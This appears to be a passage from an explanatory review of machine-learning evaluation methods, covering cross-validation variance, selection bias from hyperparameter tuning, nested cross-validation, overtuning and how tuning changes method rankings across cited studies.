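The gain depends on whether models trained on different splits make the same mistakes. If they do, testing an example a second time reveals little. Eve and colleagues estimate this from the first three to five splits. They take the correlation between two models' losses on the examples that both held out, average it over pairs of splits, and multiply by the test fraction. Calling the result $\omega$, the gain from $J$ splits is roughly

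$$\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\,\omega}.$$

For 20 splits, this is about 10 when $\omega=0.05$ and about 4 when $\omega=0.2$. A researcher can stop early if $\omega$ is high and continue if it is low.

More splits can make an estimate more accurate without making it easier to show that one method is better. Eve and colleagues found that averaging over several splits ranked methods correctly more often than a single split did. But significance tests based on one round of cross-validation detected the same differences far less often, and extra splits didn't change this.

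### Why the variance is hard to estimate

Nadeau and Bengio's correction relies on an approximation because the variance has no unbiased estimator in general. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004) proved in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* that no variance estimator based on the errors from k-fold cross-validation is unbiased for every distribution of the data.

The argument is short. Take $N$ examples in folds of $m$. Let $\sigma^2$ now be the variance of the error on one example, $c_1$ the covariance between two errors in the same fold, and $c_2$ the covariance between two errors in different folds. The variance of the cross-validation estimate is

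$$\frac{1}{N}\sigma^2+\frac{m-1}{N}c_1+\frac{N-m}{N}c_2.$$

Bengio and Grandvalet first show that an unbiased estimator would have to combine products of pairs of errors. If the mean error is $\mu$, the expected values of these products are $\sigma^2+\mu^2$, $c_1+\mu^2$ and $c_2+\mu^2$. To match the variance above, an estimator must give them the weights $1/N$, $(m-1)/N$ and $(N-m)/N$. These weights add up to one, so the estimator's expected value includes an unwanted $\mu^2$. Removing it would require the same weights to add up to zero, so no unbiased estimator exists.

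Repeating the cross-validation with different folds doesn't solve the problem, because all the repetitions use the same data. In an experiment on linear regression with outliers, the covariance between folds contributed about as much to the variance of the cross-validation estimate as the variance of the individual errors did. An error bar that ignores this covariance could be badly wrong, even with a fairly large dataset.

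The theorem doesn't rule out useful estimates, because a slightly biased estimate can be good enough, and some methods allow better estimates than others. More elaborate intervals resample the whole cross-validation procedure, but *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression* (2026) notes that they require substantial computation.

### What scarce data can't establish

Luo and Barber prove a more basic limit, which applies to any resampling scheme. Suppose a researcher has $N$ examples and wants to show that a learner trained on $n$ examples has an expected error below some threshold $\tau$. The researcher can run the learner as often as they like, even on invented data, but can't analyse how it works. The test must also be valid for every learner and every source of data, with a false positive rate of at most $\alpha$. If the learner's true expected error is $R$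 and the worst possible model has an error of $R_{\max}$, the chance that the test succeeds is at most about

$$\alpha\left(1+\frac{\tau-R}{R_{\max}-\tau}\right)^{N/n}.$$

Suppose a learner always finds a perfect classifier for a problem with two equally common classes. The researcher wants to show that it does better than guessing, so $\tau=0.5$, $R=0$ and $R_{\max}=1$. The bound becomes $2^{N/n}\alpha$. In five-fold cross-validation, $N/n$ is 1.25, so a test at the 5% level has at most about a 12% chance of showing this, even though the learner never makes a mistake. If the full dataset is four times the size of the training set, the limit rises to 80%.

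A simple test comes close to this limit. It splits the data into separate batches of $n+1$ examples, trains on $n$ examples from each batch, tests on the remaining one, and counts the mistakes. Cross-validation and other ways of reusing data can't do much better under these requirements. If the loss is unbounded, as with squared error, no valid test does better than chance.

A learner is stable if its predictions change little when one training example is removed. Luo and Barber show that assuming stability helps in evaluating a learner only if the learner is so stable that it produces models of nearly the same quality from every training set. In that case, testing one model is enough.

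The limit is severe because the test must be valid for every possible learner, including one that works well on all the data the researcher has but fails on other training sets. Few real learners behave like that, and repeated splits still give useful estimates of their average performance. But because of this limit, a confidence interval from cross-validation on a small dataset always depends on assumptions about the learner or the data. A reasonably large test set is enough to support much stronger claims about a particular trained model.

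### New splits during tuning

Resampling can also improve the search itself. Researchers normally validate every configuration on the same split to make the comparison fair. Nagler and colleagues examined drawing a new training-validation split for each configuration instead.

When all configurations share a split, some of its noise cancels, as it does when comparing two methods. If an easy validation set raises every score by the same amount, the best configuration still ranks first, and drawing a new split for each configuration would only scramble the order. But a validation set may favor one region of the range by chance. Every configuration in that region then looks better than it is, and the search is likely to choose one of them. Using a new split for each configuration makes it less likely that all the good ones score poorly by chance.

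Their theory predicts that reshuffling helps when many configurations are nearly as good as the best and the noise differs between regions of the range, and that it hurts when one configuration is clearly best or the noise affects all configurations alike. Simulations with 10,000 repetitions per setting matched these predictions. The theory also predicts that reshuffling has almost no effect on k-fold cross-validation, because any choice of folds uses each example for validation once.

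In experiments on real tuning problems, reshuffling greatly improved the results of searches that validated each configuration on a single split. With reshuffling, these searches often chose models that performed about as well on new data as those chosen by five-fold cross-validation, which trains each configuration five times.

A random search that reshuffles in this way pairs each new configuration with a new split, as in the 100-run example. A researcher can use the same 100 runs to choose a configuration and to estimate the mean over the range much more precisely than a fixed split would allow. The chosen configuration's score still has to come from test data that the search never used.

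## How far choosing the best setting inflates a score

When researchers report the best setting's score on the same data they used to choose that setting, selection bias makes the score too high. A mean over the hyperparameter range does not have this bias. In published experiments, the bias runs from a tenth of a percentage point to more than ten points. It usually distorts comparisons between methods less than it distorts the scores themselves.

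### Twenty equally good configurations

Suppose a researcher tries 20 configurations of a classifier, all with a true accuracy of 80%, and scores each one on its own 500 test items. The measured accuracies vary around 80% with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.8\times 0.2/500}$, or 1.8 points. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring configuration's measured accuracy will on average be about 3.3 points above its true accuracy.

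More generally, let $p$ be the true accuracy, $N$ the number of test items for each configuration, and $c_k$ the expected highest of $k$ draws from a standard normal distribution. The selection bias is about

$$c_k\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

For a true accuracy of 80%, this gives:

| Configurations tried | Bias with 500 test items | Bias with 5,000 test items |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.1 points | 0.7 points |
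| 20 | 3.3 points | 1.1 points |
| 100 | 4.5 points | 1.4 points |
| 1,000 | 5.8 points | 1.8 points |

The bias grows slowly with the number of configurations. Trying 1,000 instead of 20 less than doubles it.

Real configurations differ in quality, which makes the bias smaller. Suppose the true accuracies of the 20 configurations have a standard deviation of 3 points, and chance in the test items adds noise with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, as before. The best measured score will then be about 6.5 points above the mean over the range. About 4.8 of those points are a real improvement from tuning, and the other 1.7 are luck that inflates the reported score.

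### Why a shared test set reduces the inflation

Researchers normally score all their configurations on the same test items, so only the luck that differs between configurations contributes to the selection bias. If $\sigma$ is the standard error of one score and $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors in two configurations' scores, the bias for equally good configurations falls to

$$c_k\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}.$$

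The correlation $\rho$ depends on how often two models are both right or both wrong on an item. In the example, this would happen on 68% of the items if the models made mistakes independently. If it happens on 90%, $\rho$ is about 0.69 and the bias drops from 3.3 points to 1.9.

Agreement this far above chance is realistic. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 models on ImageNet. Pairs of models agreed on 85% of the images on average, whereas they would have agreed on 62% if their mistakes had been independent. Models from a random hyperparameter search on the CIFAR-10 photographs were also much more alike than expected by chance.

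The rest of the error is common to all 20 scores and has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{\rho}$, or 1.5 points in the example. Averaging over configurations can't remove it, so the mean of the 20 scores has a standard error of 1.5 points on a shared test set, compared with 0.4 if each configuration has its own test items. The mean avoids the upward bias, but it can still be substantially too high or too low.

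The bias can be much larger if researchers use earlier test scores to decide what to try next. For $k$ models chosen without looking at the test set, the largest error is on the order of $\sqrt{\log(k)/N}$, where $N$ is the number of test examples. Mania and colleagues note that a simple adaptive strategy can bias a score by as much as $\sqrt{k/N}$. Going from 100 to 10,000 models multiplies the first quantity by 1.4 and the second by 10. Researchers who built new test sets for popular benchmarks have found little sign of such extreme overfitting, and one likely reason is that the models are similar to each other.

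### Inflated scores, worse choices and wrong rankings

Selection on noisy data can cause three different problems:

- The reported score is higher than the true performance of the chosen configuration.
- The search chooses a worse configuration than another one it tried.
- A comparison puts the wrong method first.

Inflated scores, poor choices of configuration and wrong rankings of methods don't always occur together. If luck adds 3 points to every configuration of every method, every score is too high, but the choices and the ranking are still right. A researcher with very little validation data may choose a poor configuration and then measure it accurately on fresh test data. A ranking changes only if the inflation, or the loss from poor choices, differs between two methods by more than the true gap between them.

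Inflated scores were an early concern in genetics, where datasets often have thousands of measurements for a few dozen patients. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, simulated data with 20 samples in each of two classes and 6,000 gene measurements per sample. The measurements were pure noise, so no classifier could have a true error below 50%. They tuned two classifiers by cross-validation on at least 1,000 such datasets. The lowest cross-validation error on each dataset averaged 37.8% for shrunken centroids and 41.7% for a support vector machine. On more than a fifth of the datasets, this error was over 20 points too low.

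Varma and Simon give a simple reason to expect this. Suppose all $k$ configurations have the same true error, and the estimates are independent and equally likely to be too high or too low. Then the probability that the lowest estimate is below the true error is $1-(1/2)^k$, or about 0.999999 for 20 configurations.

Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, showed that continued tuning can also select worse settings. They generated 1,000 small datasets from a known distribution, so they could calculate the true error at every step. The cross-validation error kept falling throughout tuning, but the true error fell for only the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose, because the search had begun to fit noise in the sample.

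They then compared two versions of a classifier called kernel ridge regression on 13 benchmark datasets. The simple version has two hyperparameters. The flexible version has a separate scale for every input and includes the simple one as a special case. The simple version still had a significantly lower test error on most datasets, while the flexible one was significantly better on only one. On a heart disease dataset with 13 inputs, the flexible version looked better in cross-validation but had a test error of 22.8%, against 16.7% for the simple version.

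### When a shared procedure favours one method

Cawley and Talbot found that the inflation doesn't always cancel out when every method goes through the same procedure. They examined a common shortcut for datasets with 100 ready-made splits, in which researchers tune on the first five splits and use the median of the five chosen settings for all 100.

When settings were chosen anew on every split, three classifiers had almost equal average ranks over the 13 datasets, at 1.92, 2.00 and 2.08. With the shortcut, the average rank of kernel ridge regression improved to 1.54, while the other two both had 2.23. The differences between the three were still not statistically significant. But on five of the datasets, the shortcut lowered the error of kernel ridge regression by significantly more than that of a Gaussian process classifier, one of the other two. On the heart disease data, the reduction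 was 1.01 percentage points for kernel ridge regression and 0.27 for the Gaussian process classifier.

Part of this advantage arises because examples used to choose the settings reappear in later test sets, but the bias persisted in a simulation without such reuse. The median of five noisy choices is usually better than a single choice, so the shortcut hides how much unreliable tuning hurts performance, and it raises scores most where tuning is least reliable.

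Cawley and Talbot also tested the more familiar practice of tuning once on all the data, then cross-validating with the chosen settings. This understated the error of kernel ridge regression on all 13 datasets, by 0.02 to 1.19 points, even though the model had only two hyperparameters. Bouthillier and colleagues compared two estimators, and the one that needs less computation has a similar weakness.

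### Nested cross-validation

The usual remedy is to treat tuning as part of training and repeat it every time. With five folds at each level, nested cross-validation works as follows:

1. Divide the data into five outer folds and set one aside.
2. Run the complete hyperparameter search on the other four, scoring each configuration by five-fold cross-validation within them.
3. Train a model with the winning configuration on all four folds, and test it on the fold set aside.
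4. Do the same for each of the other outer folds, and average the five test scores.

*Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* points out that the statistician Mervyn Stone had defined the same procedure before it got its current name, calling it the "cross-validatory assessment of the cross-validatory choice".

The result estimates the expected score of the whole pipeline when it is trained on datasets slightly smaller than the full one. To get a model for use, the researcher runs the search once more on all the data.

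For 100 configurations, an ordinary five-fold search needs 500 trainings. Nested cross-validation with five outer folds needs $5\times(500+1)=2{,}505$, and selecting and training the final model adds another 501. This many trainings is practical for a small classifier but not for a large neural network.

In Varma and Simon's simulations, the nested estimate of error for shrunken centroids on pure noise averaged 54.2%, much closer to the true 50% than the original 37.8%. When ten of the genes did differ between the classes, the nested estimate for the support vector machine averaged 35.3%, and the true error averaged 32.0%. They attribute this slight overestimate to training on 39 samples instead of 40. That can't explain the overestimate on pure noise, where an extra sample doesn't help. A likelier cause there is that leaving out one sample makes its class the smaller one in training, which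 biases the classifier towards the wrong answer.

Nested cross-validation may be unnecessary if the aim is only to choose a method. Wainer and Cawley (2018), in *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*, compared it with ordinary cross-validation on 12 algorithms and 115 datasets. Ordinary cross-validation uses the same scores to tune each algorithm and to choose between algorithms. They randomly split each dataset in half six times, used each procedure to choose an algorithm on one half, and measured the chosen algorithm's accuracy on the other half.

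The two procedures usually chose the same algorithm or two that were almost equally accurate. Wainer and Cawley conclude that the procedure that needs less computation is good enough for most applications if the algorithms have few hyperparameters. Its scores are still too high, but this doesn't affect the choice if every algorithm's score is inflated by about the same amount.

### How often tuning goes too far

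A search goes wrong in a more harmful way when it abandons a good configuration for one that only looks better. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, call this overtuning and measure how often it happens. After $t$ trials, let $\lambda_t^*$ be the configuration with the lowest validation error so far, and let $\mathrm{test}(\lambda)$ be the error of configuration $\lambda$ on new data. The amount of overtuning is

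$$\mathrm{test}(\lambda_t^*)-\min_{t'\le t}\mathrm{test}(\lambda_{t'}^*).$$

At any point in tuning, the leader is the configuration with the best validation score so far. Overtuning is how much higher its test error is than the lowest test error of any leader up to that point. To compare problems, overtuning is divided by the largest improvement in test error that any leader made over the first configuration. Suppose the first configuration has a test error of 30%, a later leader reaches 20%, and the final choice has 22%. Overtuning is 2 percentage points, and relative overtuning is 2/10, or 0.2. A relative value of 1 means that the final choice is no better than the first configuration.

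Schneider and colleagues reanalysed seven large collections of tuning experiments, mostly on tabular data, that recorded both validation and test scores. They found no overtuning in about 60% of the searches, and in 70% the loss was less than a tenth of the possible improvement. In about 10%, overtuning cancelled all of the improvement or more. These percentages exclude the 38.5% of searches in which tuning hardly improved the test score, because the loss as a fraction of the possible improvement is unstable there.

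The amount of overtuning also varied widely between collections. One, on small neural networks for regression, showed almost none. In two others, more than half of the searches had some, and over 15% lost the whole improvement. The pooled figures therefore depend on which experiments were public.

One of the seven collections was the experiment by Nagler and colleagues on drawing new splits during tuning, which systematically varied the conditions. Schneider and colleagues fitted statistical models to 14,400 random searches from that experiment, each with 500 configurations. Overtuning was more common in longer searches, although the effect levelled off. Using 5,000 examples instead of 500 cut the odds of overtuning by almost half, and replacing a single validation split with five rounds of five-fold cross-validation cut them by more than a third. The odds were five times as high for CatBoost,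 a flexible method that combines many decision trees, as for the elastic net, a simple linear method.

Results for the same models show that the winning configuration's score can be inflated by more than the accuracy lost by not choosing the best one. With 500 examples and a single validation split, the elastic net winner's validation accuracy was about 3 points too high, but the winner was only about 1 point less accurate on new data than the best configuration in the search. For CatBoost, the winner's validation accuracy was about 5 points too high, so a comparison based on validation scores would have given CatBoost an undeserved advantage of 2 points.

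A procedure that inflates the validation score more can still choose better models. When each configuration was scored on a single validation split, drawing a new split for each one instead of sharing the same split raised the inflation by about 0.055 in ROC AUC, which runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect ranking, but also improved the chosen models by about 0.006. The larger inflation makes sense because configurations scored on different splits are no longer helped or hurt by the same chance effects, as in the example with separate test items. A researcher who preferred the procedure with less inflation would pick the one that chooses worse models.

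Overtuning is also not a good reason to avoid tuning. In an example from Schneider and colleagues, a search passes over a configuration with a 20% error and ends on one with 22%. Trying only a single configuration with a 35% error would involve no overtuning but give a much worse model.

### Tuning every method on the test set

If tuning directly on the test set inflates all methods' scores by a similar amount, their rankings could still hold. Fregonara and colleagues tested this in a large experiment published in October 2026. They used five benchmarks, which were CIFAR-10, a small artificial dataset (MNIST-1D), and three language tasks. The language tasks involve judging whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), whether two sentences mean the same thing (MRPC), and whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA).

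They compared eight neural networks on each benchmark and repeated the following procedure 30 times for each network:

1. Draw a new random split, with validation and test sets of equal size.
2. Draw 30 random configurations and train a model with each.
3. Select the model with the highest validation accuracy and the model with the highest test accuracy.
4. Compare the test accuracies of these two models.

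This required 36,000 trained models. The difference in step 4 can't be negative, because one of the two models is the one with the highest test accuracy. The average difference is a good estimate of the selection bias, because the validation and test sets are the same size and should be equally good for choosing a model.

The table gives the range over the eight networks, in percentage points of accuracy. The last two columns give the average number of network pairs, out of 28, that changed order. One column shows the effect of tuning every network on the test set, and the other shows how much the usual ranking changed between runs.

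| Benchmark | Inflation | Run-to-run standard deviation | Pairs reordered by test-set tuning | Pairs reordered between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | 0.7–1.6 | 1.8–2.5 | 2.1 | 5.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1–0.2 | 0.2–0.3 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| RTE | 1.3–2.8 | 1.8–2.7 | 2.5 | 5.2 |
| MRPC | 1.0–1.6 | 1.2–1.4 | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| CoLA | 0.2–0.9 | 0.8–1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

Tuning on the test set inflated every network's average score, but in 35 of the 40 cases the inflation was less than the run-to-run standard deviation. It was also much smaller than the formula for independent scores predicts. For 30 equally good configurations, the formula gives a bias of about 4 points with about 509 test items and 70% accuracy, as on RTE. The bias is smaller when some configurations are really better than others and when all are scored on the same test set. On CIFAR-10, tuning on the validation set and tuning on the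 test set led to the same configuration almost half the time, and in those cases there was no inflation.

Averaged over the 30 runs, the eight networks ranked in the same order under test-set tuning and ordinary tuning on MNIST-1D, CIFAR-10 and RTE. On MRPC and CoLA, one pair of neighbours swapped places, and each pair had been within 0.3 points of each other. The top network never changed. Rankings changed much more when only one network was tuned on the test set. In that case, 18 of the 40 networks across the five datasets overtook at least one rival that had beaten them under ordinary tuning.

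These results partly support comparing methods by their best scores. When every method gets the same modest random search, the inflation is usually too small and too uniform to change which one wins, so a reader can reasonably trust the order of the methods even if all the scores are too high.

On the image benchmarks, choosing the best setting inflated scores by roughly half a standard deviation. Measuring this inflation in standard deviations understates how much it matters, because averaging over repeated runs reduces random variation but not bias. Averaging four runs would bring the random error down to the size of the bias, and with more runs the bias would be the larger error.

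The rankings were also stable partly because of averaging. In a single run, which is all that many papers report, tuning on the test set changed the order of between one and four of the 28 pairs. A new split changed more than that, so for a researcher with one run, the choice of split is a bigger problem than test-set tuning.

The experiment also made equal inflation likely, because all the networks on a benchmark had the same hyperparameters, search distribution and 30 trials. Cawley and Talbot found that bias differed between classifiers tuned in different ways, and Schneider and colleagues found more inflation for flexible methods than for a simple linear one. Comparisons between very different methods are therefore less reliable than comparisons between similar networks.

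Random search is also a mild form of test-set tuning, since it doesn't use earlier scores to choose the next configuration. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that Bayesian optimisation or tuning by hand could inflate scores more. They reran one network with 100 trials per search and found that the inflation was still small compared with the run-to-run variation. But they also gave it much larger validation and test sets, of 10,000 examples each, so this doesn't show how much 100 trials would inflate scores on a small benchmark. They also didn't compare best scores with means over the range, so the study can't show which is the better basis for ranking methods.

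Tuning on the test set did not improve accuracy on new images. Fregonara and colleagues tested the chosen CIFAR-10 configurations on CIFAR-10.1, a separate set of 2,000 similar photographs. Those chosen on the test set averaged 86.12% accuracy, and those chosen on validation data averaged 86.16%. Researchers who already have a validation set therefore lose no accuracy by tuning on it, and their reported test score is free of selection bias.

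## Whether tuning changes which method wins

Tuning can reverse the order of two methods only if one gains more from it than the other. Suppose two methods score 80 and 82 at their default settings. If tuning adds 5 points to each, the second still wins. If it adds 5 points to the first and 1 to the second, the first wins by 2. The difference between the methods' gains therefore matters more than their average gain, and when the default scores are close, even a small difference in gains can change the winner.

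### Gains over default settings

Older studies of small, fast learners found that tuning made little difference on most datasets. Sipper (2022), in *High Per Parameter*, compared tuned and default settings for 13 classifiers and 13 regression methods on 250 datasets. For each of about 30 random splits per dataset, a Bayesian optimisation program tried 50 configurations on the training data, and Sipper measured how much better the best one did than the default on the test data. The median improvement in accuracy was zero for eight of the 13 classifiers and at most 1.9% for the other five.

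Random forest had a median gain of zero but a mean gain of 154%, because the default settings occasionally did so badly that tuning produced an enormous percentage gain. Sipper also ranked the methods by a score that combines medians, means and spreads, and random forest had the most to gain of the classifiers, although Probst and colleagues, whom Sipper cites, had found that it gained the least of six methods. Some regression methods gained a lot even on a typical dataset, with a median improvement in R² (a measure of fit) of 25% for linear support vector regression and about 70% for kernel ridge regression.

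Sipper compared each method only with itself, so these figures don't show whether tuning changes rankings. The 13 classifiers also didn't include the RBF support vector machine, which gained 16.5 points over its defaults when Bagnall and Cawley tuned it.

In *Importance of Tuning Hyperparameters of Machine Learning Algorithms*, Weerts, Müller and Vanschoren (2020) studied an RBF support vector machine and a random forest. They fixed one hyperparameter at a time to a default value, tuned the others with 100 random trials, and compared the result with tuning all of them. For each of 59 datasets, they set the default to the value that had most often worked well on the other 58.

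For six of the nine hyperparameters, using the default did not lower accuracy on average. Fixing the minimum number of training examples in each leaf of a tree at its default raised the random forest's accuracy by 0.3 points. A thorough search would have found the default value or something better, so 100 trials were too few to tune everything well. The exception was gamma, which controls how sharply the support vector machine's boundary can curve. Fixing it at one common value lowered accuracy by 1.8 points on average and by far more on a few datasets. A default that adjusts gamma to the number of inputs reduced the average loss to 0.4 points.

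Skipping tuning therefore lowers a method's score only a little when its important hyperparameters have good defaults, but can lower it a lot when they don't. Weerts and colleagues also found that early in the search, fixing a hyperparameter usually gave better validation scores than tuning it along with the rest. For gamma and two other hyperparameters, tuning everything gave better scores only after 15 to 30 trials. A researcher who can run only a few trials may get a higher score, and a fairer comparison, by tuning fewer hyperparameters.

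### Exhaustive searches of small models

Searches of 50 or 100 trials might have missed much better configurations. In *EXATUNE*, Dick and Lonsway (2026) evaluated all 285,080 configurations on eight grids by five-fold cross-validation to map everything a search could find. They used small models, such as ridge regression, random forests and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees.

A search of 100 trials found configurations that scored very close to the best on each grid. Across the seven grids with results, random search scored 0.0022 lower on average, where 1 is a perfect score, and two more elaborate search methods scored 0.0011 lower.

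The grids differed greatly in how many good configurations they contained. Dick and Lonsway counted the configurations that scored below the grid's best by no more than 5% of the difference between its best and worst scores. The last column of the table gives the number of random trials needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one such configuration.

| Model and dataset | Share of the grid near the top | Random trials needed |
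|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression, diabetes | 57% | 4 |
| XGBoost, Titanic passengers | 13% | 23 |
| Nearest neighbours, wine | 2% | 149 |
| XGBoost, gestational diabetes | under 0.1% | about 3,000 or more |

A narrow peak can matter less than one would expect from these numbers. On the gestational diabetes data, 100 random trials reached a score of 0.9725, compared with 0.9742 for the best configuration on the grid. With 3,525 patient records, an accuracy near 97% has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, which is larger than this 0.17-point gap. The grid's best score is also the highest of 4,862 noisy scores, so selection bias probably accounts for part of its lead.

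Dick and Lonsway argue that ordinary searches miss features of the full grid, such as regions where performance suddenly collapses. Missing these regions matters little to someone who keeps only the best configuration. We can't tell from the grids whether tuning changes which method wins, because each dataset was used with only one kind of model. The grids do suggest that a modest search is enough to measure a method's tuned performance for small models like these.

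### Ten algorithms on 114 datasets

A much larger study, *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, published by Omi and colleagues in September 2026, compared ten algorithms directly. Training its 162,864 policies took nearly a million hours of graphics-processor time. The algorithms learn from recordings of earlier behaviour and can't practise the task during training. Some imitate the recorded actions, and others use recorded rewards to try to improve on them.

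Half of the 114 datasets involve continuous control, such as making simulated robots walk, open doors or cross mazes. The other half come from Atari video games, on which the researchers ran only five of the algorithms. Most algorithms had about 200 trials per dataset. A policy scores 0 if it does no better than random actions and 1 if it matches the behaviour in the recordings. Omi and colleagues summarised the scores in two ways:

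- The interquartile mean drops the highest and lowest quarters of the scores and averages the rest.
- The optimality gap is the average shortfall from a score of 1, counting scores above 1 as no shortfall.

To see how tuning affects published methods, they also ran the original code for five of the algorithms with the settings the inventors recommended. Where a dataset had no recommended settings, they used the published settings for the most similar dataset. On the 49 datasets in this comparison, the tuned versions did substantially better, and the ranking changed. BCQ, which restricts its policy to actions like those in the recordings, was ahead of another algorithm, IQL, at the published settings, but IQL was ahead on both summaries after tuning.

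Tuning may not explain the whole change, because the tuned versions also used different code. Omi and colleagues checked this for one algorithm, CQL, whose tuned results were surprisingly poor on continuous control. The original code did about as well as their own version, so a simple programming error in their CQL code is unlikely, but code differences could still have affected the results for BCQ and IQL.

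Tuning also raised the ranking of behaviour cloning, the simplest method, which copies the recorded actions. Earlier comparisons often placed it near the bottom. After tuning, it ranked around the middle on continuous control and second on Atari, behind a variant that copies only the more successful recordings.

Finding a good configuration and ranking the algorithms took different numbers of trials. In continuous control, the ranking was still changing after the 25 to 50 trials that brought most of the improvement. On Atari, the ranking mostly settled within 10 to 25 trials, while the best scores kept rising. Researchers therefore can't assume a ranking is final just because scores have stopped improving.

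The choice of which hyperparameters to tune also matters. On Atari, the learning rate had the strongest association with performance for every algorithm. In continuous control, the most influential hyperparameter was often a different one, such as the weight on future rewards for BCQ or the network size for Decision Transformer. Tuning only the learning rate would help some algorithms much more than others.

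Even with thorough tuning, the winner depended on the datasets. Omi and colleagues drew thousands of random subsets of the 57 continuous-control datasets. An algorithm other than the overall winner came first on both summaries in about 25% of subsets with ten datasets and about 15% of those with 20. A researcher with a fixed number of runs may therefore learn more about which method is better in general by adding datasets than by extending every search to 200 trials.

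### Averaging the top quarter

Omi and colleagues reported neither the best configuration nor the mean over the range. For each algorithm and dataset, they averaged the scores of the top 25% of configurations. If $v_{(1)},\dots,v_{(m)}$ are the scores from lowest to highest and $m$ is a multiple of four, this is

$$\frac{4}{m}\sum_{j=3m/4+1}^{m}v_{(j)}.$$

A made-up example with eight configurations per method shows how it differs from the other two measures:

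| Method | Scores | Mean | Top-quarter mean | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 20, 40, 60, 70, 75, 80, 84, 96 | 65.6 | 90.0 | 96 |
| F | 70, 78, 82, 85, 88, 90, 92, 93 | 84.8 | 92.5 | 93 |

F leads by 19 points on the mean, mostly because the mean includes settings that nobody would keep after trying them. E leads by 3 points on the best score because of a single configuration, which may have been lucky. F leads by 2.5 points on the top-quarter mean, which leaves out the bad settings and gives E's 96 only half the weight. With 200 trials, the top quarter would contain 50 configurations, so one lucky score would have little effect on the average.

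If the trials had been drawn at random, the middle of the top quarter would be the 87.5th percentile of the range, which is about the median score for the best of five random trials. The measure would then suit someone who can run only a few trials. But the search was partly adaptive, so the top quarter of its trials is probably better than the top quarter of the range. The measure therefore depends on how Omi and colleagues searched as well as on the algorithm.

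They checked this with new training runs in continuous control. For each algorithm and dataset, they trained the configuration at the 95th percentile of the search with five seeds. The interquartile means and optimality gaps were almost the same as those from the top-quarter averages. They compared the rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders. It was 0.94 for the interquartile mean and 0.83 for the optimality gap, so the two procedures ordered roughly 3% and 8% of the pairs differently.

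The close match is good evidence that luck in the search did not greatly inflate the top-quarter averages. However, two errors may partly cancel. Choosing the top quarter by the same scores that are then averaged makes the result too high, while including configurations below the 95th percentile lowers it. The match also depends on the top quarter being fairly uniform, as it was in these experiments. If a method has one narrow peak, its top-quarter mean could be far below what it achieves when well tuned.

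### More configurations or more repeats

Omi and colleagues found more variation between configurations than between seeds in 92% of 731 algorithm-dataset pairs, and in 83% after removing outlying configurations. This seems to conflict with Bouthillier and colleagues' finding that data splits cause the most variation, and that repeating the hyperparameter search causes only about as much as changing the initial weights.

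Omi and colleagues compared untuned configurations from wide ranges. The learning rate, for example, usually ran from 0.00001 to 0.01. Bouthillier and colleagues instead repeated the whole tuning process and compared the configurations it selected. Different searches may select different configurations, but nearly all of those selected perform well.

Suppose the scores in a hyperparameter range are spread evenly between 50 and 90, with no noise. The standard deviation between single configurations is 11.5 points. If a researcher repeatedly runs a random search of 200 trials and keeps the best score from each search, the standard deviation between those best scores is only 0.2 points. If changing the data split moves scores by 2 points, that shift is small compared with the variation between single configurations but ten times the variation between search winners.

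The results for the top quarter support this explanation. In that quarter, performance varied about as much across configurations as across seeds, which is close to what Bouthillier and colleagues found for repeated searches. Omi and colleagues kept each dataset fixed, so their results don't show whether performance varies more across configurations than across data splits.

Researchers who don't yet know any good settings should use their runs to try more configurations, because extra seeds would only measure a poor configuration more precisely. Once several configurations perform about equally well, new splits and seeds are more useful.

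Extra seeds can also matter during the search, because a noisy score can lead researchers to choose the wrong configuration. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* measures how often this produces a wrong ranking. Patterson and colleagues ran four algorithms on six small tasks, with 48 or 72 configurations per algorithm and 250 runs of each configuration on each task. They treated the ranking from all the runs as correct, then simulated 10,000 papers that tuned each algorithm separately for each task with fewer runs. The table shows how often those papers ranked the algorithms wrongly:

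| Task | 3 runs per configuration | 10 runs | 30 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 47% | 31% | 22% | 1% |
| Cartpole | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cliff World | 54% | 19% | 14% | 0% |
| Lunar Lander | 16% | 7% | 1% | 0% |
| Mountain Car | 22% | 9% | 7% | 0% |
| Puddle World | 18% | 16% | 8% | 0% |

These searches already covered a dense grid, so adding configurations would not have fixed the errors and could have made it more likely that a configuration won by chance. On Acrobot, even 30 runs per configuration gave a wrong order more than a fifth of the time. Few researchers could run a large network that many times per configuration.

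### One setting for every task

Patterson and colleagues propose choosing a single configuration for all the tasks, which takes four steps:

1. Run every configuration on every task a few times.
2. Convert each score to the fraction of all the scores on that task that are lower, so that tasks with different scales count equally.
3. Choose the configuration with the highest average across tasks.
4. Run that configuration many more times on every task, and report the new scores.

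The new procedure ranked the four algorithms correctly in all 10,000 simulated experiments when it used three runs per configuration in the first step and 250 in the last. Such an experiment took about 1,760 hours of processor time. Tuning for each task with ten runs per configuration took about 2,210 hours and still gave the errors in the table. This comparison favours the new procedure, because a ranking averaged over six tasks is easier to get right than six separate rankings. The new procedure's conclusions about individual tasks were less consistent.

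In an example with these algorithms, using one setting for all tasks did not change the ranking, but it revealed failures that tuning for each task had hidden. The algorithm DeepQ looked reliable when tuned for each task, but with its best shared setting it did worse than random actions on Cliff World and Lunar Lander.

Bad settings lower an algorithm's mean over the range, but they don't count in this procedure because Patterson and colleagues look only for one setting that works everywhere. Their measure suits an algorithm whose inventors could publish it with fixed settings.

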